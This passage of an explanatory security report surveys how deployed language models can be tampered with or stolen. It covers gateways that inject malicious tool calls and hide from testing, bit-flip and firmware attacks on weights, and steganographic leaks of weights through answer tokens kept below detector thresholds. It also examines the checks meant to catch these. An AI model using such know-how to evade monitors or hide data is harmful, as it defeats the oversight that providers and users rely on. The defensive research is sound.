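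A government may be able to demand data from a provider even when the server is in another country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that China's privacy rules for generative AI forbid providers to "unlawfully" retain or share records that identify users. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not protect a foreign company that reaches a Chinese model through an overseas reseller. Dragos found no evidence that a state was behind the visits to its links.

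When a system leaves a provider with nothing to hand over, a government can also demand that the provider change it. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple then withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users. A government could similarly order an inference provider to start logging. Customers relying on zero data retention would get no warning, but attestation would reveal the change unless the government also controlled the hardware keys or the software that does the checking.

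### Old prompts in recorded traffic

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a conversation today can store it in case it can be decrypted later. If a service handles a billion requests a day at 10 kilobytes each, a day's traffic takes up 10 terabytes, which an intelligence agency could easily store. An eavesdropper can also apply attacks like Whisper Leak to old recordings, because padding that a provider added in 2025 does not change the packet sizes in traffic recorded in 2024.

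On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies will now move to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the weaknesses are real and concern algorithms in current use, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the weaknesses do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

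Whether an attacker can decrypt recordings of old prompts depends on which part of TLS is weak. At the start of a connection, the two sides exchange public values and use them to compute a secret key, which then encrypts the conversation. Modern versions of TLS use new values for every connection, so an attacker who steals a server's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt past recordings. But the recordings include the public values, and anyone who finds a practical way to compute the secret key from them can decrypt the prompts and answers, even if the provider has deleted its own copies.

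A weakness in digital signatures, which TLS uses to prove a server's identity, would let an attacker impersonate a provider in new connections but not read prompts sent over earlier ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said which algorithms are affected, so customers cannot yet tell which of these situations they face.

Some recorded traffic is already safer because major browsers and network companies began combining a conventional key exchange with a post-quantum one before the announcement. An eavesdropper has to break both to recover the key. However, each hop is encrypted separately, so a prompt may travel from the browser to a gateway under the combined method and then to the model host under the conventional one. An eavesdropper on the second connection has to break only the conventional key exchange.

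Customers cannot recall traffic that somebody has already recorded, so the remaining precaution is to replace any passwords, API keys or other changeable details that appeared in their prompts. This doesn't protect information they can't change, such as a patient's diagnosis or a source's name. The move to new standards in 2027 will protect only what customers send afterwards.

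## Whether an intruder can change a model's behaviour unnoticed

An intruder who can read prompts can often also change the answers. A company may discover that someone stole a prompt when the thief uses a password from it, but an altered answer can pass for one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Crude changes are usually discovered quickly, but a change that affects few requests, or only one person's, could last much longer because providers and customers rarely run the checks that would find it.

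An intruder can alter a deployed model without retraining it in at least five places:

| Place | Access needed | How selective the change can be | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Permission to edit the service's configuration | By topic, or by user if the service builds prompts individually | Readable text, usually with an edit history |
| Gateway | Control of the gateway | Any user, request or time | None at the model host, whose own records look normal |
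| Serving software | Control of a server or of a software release | Anything the program can recognise in a request | Altered files, unless the change exists only in memory |
| Weights in memory | High privileges on the server, or a program on the same accelerator | Everyone that server handles, or anyone whose text contains a trigger | Lost at the next restart, while the stored file stays intact |
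| Firmware | Control of a management controller or network card | As selective as the software or weights it alters | Largely invisible to security programs in the operating system |

### The system prompt

Changing the system prompt takes the least skill, because it is ordinary text. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, on the social network X. The new text was an instruction to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when people asked about something else.

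xAI had a review process for such changes, but somebody circumvented it, as the company admitted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February, The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes.

Users noticed the May change to Grok's instructions the same day because Grok posts its replies in public and many were plainly off topic. An instruction that applied only to questions about one company's shares would have produced far fewer odd answers, and users of a private chat service could not have seen each other's answers to compare them.

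xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can review each change. This makes a quiet edit riskier for an employee, but a published file doesn't prove that the servers are using it. A service can also add further instructions for particular users that never appear in the public version.

### The gateway

The survey of 428 gateways cited earlier is the best evidence that some operators already alter answers. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on Shopify and the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they opened an account on each, connected a coding agent in an isolated environment and ran every command the gateway returned.

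One paid gateway (3.6 percent of the paid group) and eight free ones (2 percent of the free group) inserted malicious code, but a single paid case is too few to show that paid gateways are more likely to do so. Seventeen gateways used Amazon credentials that the researchers had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. The sample came from the cheap end of the market, so these rates can't be generalized to large, established gateways.

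The malicious gateways altered tool calls, which are the model's commands to the user's machine. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the machine carries out these commands, so an altered one takes effect at once. A gateway can replace the whole command, or it can change only the name of a software package so that the command refers to a package the attacker controls. The package change is easy to overlook because the rest of the answer is genuine.

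Two of the nine also hid what they were doing. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a customer who tested it with 20 would have found nothing wrong. The other acted only when an agent was working without human approval on projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go.

An honest gateway can pass on the same danger if it buys its own access from a careless or malicious supplier. To test this, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly protected decoy gateways. The decoys soon attracted other people's traffic, handling two billion tokens and exposing 99 credentials in 440 coding sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled the decoy could have run commands on the agent's machine.

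The follow-up study *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested whether four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) resist such changes, using 400 malicious insertions. The crudest insertions replaced the model's whole response. For the subtlest, a language model rewrote the insertion to resemble the statistical pattern of normal answers. According to *Router-Side Injection* (2026), the agents' defence rate without added protection was zero at every level of subtlety.

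Customers can add some protection themselves. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that blocks any command a written policy doesn't allow, a filter for unusual responses, and a log whose past entries nobody can alter. The gate is useful against a gateway that imitates the model's style, because it checks only the command, not the wording around it. It can't stop a wrong medical answer, which contains no command. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a more general remedy, running the part of the gateway that handles traffic inside an attested enclave so that the gateway's operator cannot change anything.

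### The serving software

An intruder who controls the serving software can add hidden text to a prompt, redirect selected requests to another model or interfere with the choice of the next token. The software has the full prompt, so the intruder can make these changes depend on any word in it. Flaws like ShadowMQ and poisoned releases like LiteLLM's give an intruder this access.

Researchers demonstrated a lasting change of this kind in 2026. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), they used a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for running AI agents, to reach the serving program Ollama and poison a model's behaviour. They got in by DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website makes a visitor's browser treat a program on the local network as part of the site. Nvidia patched the flaw in August.

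Operators can detect altered files by comparing their fingerprints with those of the official release. But if an intruder changes only the running program, the files still match.

### The weights in memory

The same gap exists for weights. An operator may check the model file before loading it, but the answers come from the copy in the accelerator's memory. The security company Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the checks and the state that produces answers, in a report quoted by International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

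An attacker may not need administrator rights to exploit the gap. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an ordinary user's program could alter a model's weights on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU also available in the cloud. The program used Rowhammer, an attack that reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row, which can flip a stored bit from 1 to 0 or the reverse. The attack flipped eight bits in total, and a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80 percent.

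One bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store numbers. In a common 16-bit format, a weight has the value

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is a five-bit number that sets the weight's size and m adds the detail. Flipping the highest bit of e from 0 to 1 raises e by 16, so the weight becomes 2^16, or 65,536, times as large. A weight of 0.01 turns into about 655 and overwhelms the other weights in the same calculation.

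Users would soon notice a model that had lost most of its accuracy, so GPUHammer is better evidence for sabotage than for quiet manipulation. A subtle change would require flipping particular bits, but Rowhammer works only where the memory happens to be weak. Such a change may still be possible, since Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that used bit flips to insert backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger.

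The attack also works only if the attacker's program shares an accelerator with the victim's model and if error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs flipped bits, is off. ECC can slow the accelerator and take up memory, and some cloud hosts let customers disable it. A host can prevent sharing by giving a model whole accelerators to itself.

ECC may not remain a complete defence. Earlier attacks produced only tens of flips in each bank of memory, which ECC could handle, but *GPUThor* (2026) uses less regular access patterns to attack accelerators with ECC switched on. A related attack, GPUBreach, used bit flips to gain control of the whole system. The accelerators that run the largest models use high-bandwidth memory, unlike the A6000, but they may also be vulnerable, since laboratory tests have induced bit flips in an older generation of that memory.

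### Firmware and network cards

An intruder below the operating system can change weights far more precisely. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) describes a demonstration that Eclypsium carried out with Nvidia and published on 29 October 2026. The attack starts from the baseboard management controller or from a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that handles networking and encryption for the server. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) explains that an attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory.

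In one test, altered weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the change took less than a minute and users would not notice it. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could bias a coding model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency". The result would resemble the package swaps in the gateway study, but the network traffic would show no tampering because the model itself would have written the unsafe package's name.

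In the demonstration, the attacker already has access to the DPU or management controller, and certain protections are off. Nvidia replied that the industry knows of these scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block them. Eclypsium says the controls work only if operators configure them properly, so the practical risk depends on how many data centres have done so. Eclypsium sells protection for AI infrastructure, and Nvidia was announcing its own security platform, so both companies gain from attention to the problem. Two independent hardware experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.

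Attackers have ways to get the access that the demonstration assumes. In *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov of Eclypsium showed how to bypass the check on startup software in Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU, install malware that loads before the operating system and attack the server's memory from there. Nvidia's own researchers have reached similar conclusions about management controllers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that they found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware and built nine working exploits.

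Criminals or spies have also attacked such controllers. According to Cyber Security News (2026), CISA in June 2025 added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities a flaw that lets attackers bypass the controller's login, the first of its kind on the list. This is evidence that attackers reach these controllers, but not that they use them to alter models.

Firmware is a difficult target for an intruder who needs to change the model only once. Geller notes that Eclypsium itself considers the host's operating system and drivers the easiest target. The advantage of attacking firmware is that malware in the DPU can survive a server restart, which reloads clean weights, and then make the change again.

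### Three accidental changes at Anthropic

Accidents give some idea of how long a hidden change might last at a large provider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.
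- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Missing tokens.** In late August, new code exposed an old compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. Anthropic reversed the code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

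Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open the investigation that found the faults until late August. Its benchmarks had missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Users sent to the wrong server tended to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw none.

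A deliberate change could be harder to find, because an intruder would avoid anything as obvious as stray Thai characters. But Anthropic has since introduced more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on live systems, so a similar fault might not last 30 days now.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation because they limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Zero data retention can slow an investigation too, because the provider has less to examine when customers report strange answers.

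### Comparing many answers

A customer who suspects a change can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. Gao and colleagues introduced an early method, Model Equality Testing, in 2024. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how it works. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems, collects a set of answers from each and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions where two texts have the same character. The test then calculates

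difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets of outputs come from the same model, the result is close to zero. The tester needs no access to the service's internals, so a customer can use the test to check whether a host is secretly running a cheaper version. Hosts do vary, and when Moonshot AI checked companies that serve its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 percent of the time.

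Comparing whole sets of answers is much less useful against an intruder who alters only a few of them, because the many normal answers hide the altered ones. To catch such an intruder, a checker has to be able to judge each answer separately.

### Recomputing a single answer

Repeating a request isn't enough to show whether an answer is genuine, because an unaltered model can answer the same prompt differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order can depend on which other requests are processed in the same batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different answers.

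Their method, Token-DiFR, removes the deliberate randomness and allows for the rounding. A model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same sequence. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise, so only rounding should make their totals differ.

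The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the finished answer. At each position, it measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the highest total is 5.5. Rounding could explain why the provider chose a token with 5.4, but a token with 2.1 suggests that somebody used different weights, a different prompt or different software, or edited the text afterwards.

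In tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. This leaves an intruder little room to change the text. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected 4-bit quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save money. Small changes were harder to detect when the honest servers used two types of accelerator, because the normal variation was larger.

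Checking an answer takes less computation than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Karvonen and colleagues say checking is often three to five times as fast. Checking every answer would therefore add roughly 20 to 33 percent to a provider's computation, and checking a sample would add much less.

The checker must have the weights, so customers can use this method on models whose weights are public but not on Claude or GPT. For those, the developer or an auditor it trusts has to do the checking. The reference copy must also use the intended system prompt and run on separate machines, or it may reproduce the intruder's change. A provider that checks only its own records will miss changes made by a gateway that edits answers after they are recorded.

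Averaging over hundreds of tokens can hide one large deviation, such as a single malicious package name in a long answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also describe scores that give more weight to rare, large deviations. Providers could use the same kind of check to look for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers.

### What a signature would prove

Signed responses would deal with dishonest gateways using fewer resources. The provider would use a private key to compute a signature from each answer, and the customer's program would check the signature with the matching public key. If a gateway changed even one character of the answer, the check would fail. Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced any such protection between the model and the customer.

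The signature has to cover the request as well as the answer. Otherwise a gateway could add a hidden instruction to the prompt and return the model's correctly signed response to the altered prompt. Signing would also be inconvenient for legitimate gateways that convert answers from one provider's format to another's, because they would have to pass on the signed original with the converted version.

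A signature proves only where an answer came from. If an intruder has altered the weights or the serving software, the provider will sign the altered answers too. Attestation also proves which code the server loaded, but that code may have a flaw, as SGLang did at NEAR AI.

In theory, a provider could attach a mathematical proof that it ran the right model on the right input, but current methods are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that needed about 44 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a model with only seven billion weights.

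### Catching a change to one request in 1,000

An intruder who controls one of 1,000 identical servers can alter about one request in 1,000. If a checker recomputes n randomly chosen answers and recognises every altered one, its chance of catching the intruder at least once is

1 − 0.999^n

The chance is 63 percent after 1,000 checks, 95 percent after 2,995 and 99 percent after 4,603. A large provider could run 2,995 checks many times a day, while a customer who sends 50 requests a day would need two months.

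Real checkers miss some altered answers and wrongly flag some unaltered ones. If this one recognises only half of the altered answers, it needs about 5,990 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. False alarms are a bigger problem. A checker that wrongly flags one unaltered answer in 1,000 would produce about three false alarms in 3,000 checks, alongside three correct flags. Six flags where three were expected could easily be chance. Telling an altered model from an unaltered one by counting flags takes roughly 16,000 checks, unless somebody can investigate each flagged answer.

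Tests that compare averages do far worse. Suppose the tester scores each answer, and altered answers differ from normal ones by one standard deviation. If one answer in 1,000 is altered, the average moves by only a thousandth of a standard deviation. Detecting that shift reliably takes about 11 million answers, even if the tester knows the normal average exactly.

### When the change affects only one user

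All these figures apply only if altered answers turn up at random. If the intruder's change affects only the answers sent to one user's account, outside researchers who test the service from their own accounts will never see an altered answer, however many requests they send.

The provider can check a random sample of all traffic, but a single user accounts for very little of it. If the target sends one request in every 10 million, the provider needs about 30 million random checks for a 95 percent chance of including one of the target's. Checking one answer from each account instead would catch an intruder who alters everything the target receives, but would probably miss one who alters only answers about a particular merger. To catch that intruder, the provider would have to check nearly every answer and keep each prompt until it had done so.

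The target is better placed than outside researchers to notice the change, because their own requests trigger it. They can send important questions to a second provider or through an unconnected account and look for differences that matter, such as an unfamiliar software package. If the model is openly available and the seed is known, they can have the exact answer recomputed elsewhere.

Providers can also make users harder to single out, for example by sending requests through relays, as Apple, Meta and Google do. If the request carries no account name either, an intruder at the server has to recognise the target from the prompt. That protects someone who asks a common question, but not a lawyer who submits a contract that names the client.

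## Whether model weights can be stolen from inference servers

An intruder who can alter a model's weights in an accelerator's memory can usually read them too, and may prefer to copy them. Accelerators compute with decrypted weights, so every site that serves the model holds a full, readable set in memory while the service runs, and the developer has to defend each site. An enclave shields that memory, but an intruder who exploits a flaw in the code running inside the enclave can still reach the weights.

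The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a thief needs much longer to send them out than to send a stolen password.

### How long the copying takes

The basic calculation is

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outgoing bits per second

One terabyte is eight trillion bits. At different speeds, a thief would need this long to send it:

| Outgoing speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
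| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years |

The last speed comes from the MIRI example cited earlier, in which copying a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes over three years. MIRI calculated this for a different problem, checking whether a state is complying with an AI treaty. A state that cheats has to stay hidden throughout, because it loses as soon as inspectors catch it, while a thief only has to stay hidden until the copy is complete. A slow connection therefore gives the defender time to notice the theft, but this helps only if someone is monitoring for it.

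The calculation also assumes that the weights leave over a network, not on a stolen disk.

### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. If outgoing traffic rises unusually, security systems can block it. The limits were part of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a tier of Anthropic's own safety policy that is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic had added more than 100 security controls for this tier, many of them standard practice, and described the limits as more specific to protecting weights.

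Anthropic's announcement didn't specify the speed limits on outgoing data. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough. One immediate benefit of the limits was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats it was addressing, and said it might eventually have to keep weights on disconnected networks.

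Model weights may be less protected at partner sites. Anthropic requires other companies that host its models to have equivalent security. Its published examples of this security include audit logs, penetration tests and multi-factor authentication, but not limits on outgoing data. If one site lacks such a limit, a thief can steal the same weights there.

Developers also need an authorised fast route that is exempt from their own limits, because sending a one-terabyte model to a new site within an hour takes more than 2 gigabits per second. A thief who takes over that route can ignore the limits elsewhere. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's request for access to weights, which makes a single stolen account less useful.

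The answers sent to customers are a harder exception. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second carries roughly 3,000 tokens per second, enough for 60 people who each receive 50. A popular service needs far more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing the answers, because text generally compresses better than weights. The operator could then set a lower limit without sending customers less text. The paper also proposes having the most capable model send only very short replies to a weaker model, which would write the full answer. That would cut the traffic much further, but customers would no longer get the stronger model's writing.

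### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide stolen data in the model's answers, a technique called steganography. Several words could often come next in a sentence, and the intruder can encode bits in the choice among them. An accomplice then collects the answers through an ordinary account. The volume of traffic stays normal, so a limit on outgoing data doesn't catch the theft.

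Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. They estimate that an intruder could steal the weights in about a day if nobody checked the answers. This worst case assumes the intruder can use everything the service sends. An intruder who controls one server in 1,000 would need about 1,000 times as long.

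Each extra day gives the defender another chance to notice. If the chance of detection is p per day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability

(1 − p)^T

If a theft has a 1 percent chance of being stopped each day, one that takes 200 days succeeds 13 percent of the time, while one that takes 14 days succeeds 87 percent of the time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to show why the size of the stolen file matters, and argues that thieves could save a lot of time by compressing the weights before sending them. Developers also compress models, but their compressed models have to run efficiently straight away, whereas a thief can accept more damage and repair it afterwards with further training.

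In their main test, Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6 percent lower. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The evidence for large models is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not test a restored model. Many services already store their weights at 8 or 4 bits, so a thief would gain less by compressing them.

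Brown and colleagues also studied defences, including ways to make weights harder to compress. They consider a hidden watermark in the weights the most practical defence because it requires few resources and is fairly robust. A watermark can help a developer trace a stolen copy, but only after the theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A provider can limit how much data an intruder hides in a model's answers by recomputing them on a trusted copy of the model, a check that can also reveal altered weights. Rinberg and colleagues propose that the provider log every prompt, answer and seed, and that a separate server recompute a random sample of the answers.

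In the experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2 percent of positions. If each of those positions has two plausible tokens, an intruder can hide one bit there and nothing elsewhere, which averages 0.02 bits per token. An intruder who could choose freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could send 17 bits per token.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models of 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chats. For Qwen3-30B, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel without detection. At that rate, the theft in their example would take more than 200 days instead of one.

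That result depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has not compromised the checking server and cannot alter the logs.
- The intruder cannot predict which answers the provider will check.
- Every outgoing answer belongs to a logged prompt.
- No data leaves through side channels or on stolen hardware.

An attacker who can take over the inference servers would probably also attack the logs and the checking server. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suggest isolating the checking server, if necessary by disconnecting it completely. A data diode could still deliver the logs to it.

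The paper also reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 10^-2 (1 percent) in one place and 10^-2 percent (0.01 percent) in another. The difference matters because the method classifies individual tokens. If errors were independent, a 1 percent rate would flag about 99 percent of honest 500-token answers, while a 0.01 percent rate would flag about 5 percent.

How well the 2025 detector works depends heavily on when it raises an alarm. In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set it to do so at the first token it classified as dangerous. It missed every simulated attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, yet raised alarms on nearly every honest series of 250 answers. The detector classified a token as dangerous only if it was unlikely given the seed and fell outside the model's top few choices. It missed the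 attacks because the intruder stuck to likely tokens, and it raised false alarms because rounding occasionally produced an unlikely token in honest answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this failure doesn't refute their calculated limit.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence across answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the checker multiplies it by

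1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a set size and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. The full test averages seven such scores, each with its own size threshold. The average tends to stay low for honest traffic and grows when there is a steady excess of mismatches. The checker raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long it runs, provided that the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay the same.

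This test caught an intruder who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can make only changes that ordinary rounding could also have produced. The test caught such an intruder leaking 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B in every trial, but it never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B within 250 answers.

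At 0.03 bits per token, a thief needs about 270 trillion tokens to send one terabyte. For a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes, or roughly 250 billion tokens, a day, the theft would take about three years even if the intruder controlled every server. If 14-fold compression worked on the model, the theft would take about 11 weeks. Checking answers makes theft much slower, but compression could undo most of that delay.

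It does far less to protect small secrets. At the same rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. A thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage needs only that key to read them. Developers therefore have to limit outgoing data from storage as well as from inference servers, even if the stored data is encrypted.

### Copying a model through its answers

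A competitor can obtain much of a model's value without breaking into a server. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but American AI companies restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

Six Chinese companies have broken such restrictions on an industrial scale, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September. The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges from late 2024 onwards, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarises the allegations against each:

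| Company | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, from late 2024, to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Claude and GPT models among others, from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude models and GPT-5, in late 2025, for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models, in late 2025, for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT models, in late 2025 and early 2026, for its Step 4 model |
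| Z.AI | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The companies allegedly used the developers' own interfaces, cloud hosts and gateways that hide who the customer is. They also went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around the ban on access from China, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. It also checked the quality of the answers, in case the provider had deliberately made them worse.

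Spreading requests over many accounts makes them hard to distinguish from normal use. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Chinese labs through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of only about 667 per account.

Limits on outgoing data would not stop distillation, because a billion tokens is only about four gigabytes of text. Recomputation would not stop it either, because every answer does come from the unaltered model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share information about suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse answers without knowing why. It would also make it harder for customers to tell a provider's countermeasure from an intruder's tampering.

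### How well the accusations hold up

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It said that distillation was common practice and that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

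Moonshot employee Randy Xia had answered a similar White House accusation in July about the company's K3 model and Anthropic's Fable. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Xia's reply that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record for training a frontier model. Two weeks is too short to build such a model from scratch, but it may be long enough to use another model's answers in the last stage of training, so the reply weakens the accusation without disproving it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers also said at the time that evidence was lacking.

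The September advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind, but the two American models still came out after the stated period.

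The claim that Chinese companies collected answers in bulk is better supported than claims about how much those answers improved their models. American providers can see the accounts and the traffic, but the improvement is much harder to establish from outside. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the published figures do not measure how much it contributed.

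### What distillation yields and what only the weights give

Distillation can shorten development and save money on research, but it produces an imitation. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April 2026 that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals and that their makers can strip out the safeguards. The imitator also needs a capable starting model and enough accelerators to train it. The model learns only from the answers the imitator collects, so the imitator has to keep collecting as the original improves. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios expects this to become harder as providers get better at detecting it.

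A thief who has the weights and the software to run them has the complete model at once, including abilities that the provider's filters keep from customers. The thief can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. The thief can also steal a model that the developer has never sold, which outsiders could not distil. However, the copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a better version, so a theft that takes three years may yield little of value.

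A company that wants a cheap coding assistant has little reason to steal a model's weights, because it can pay to use the model instead. A state that wants a model for attacking foreign networks has a stronger reason, because the provider may refuse its requests and can log who made them.

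## Whether confidential computing holds up in practice

Confidential computing is supposed to keep prompts and weights hidden from whoever runs the server. Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the enclaves in current Intel and AMD processors, in several cases with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Intruders have also got into two commercial services that advertise enclaves, without needing to break the hardware.

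### Cheap devices between processor and memory

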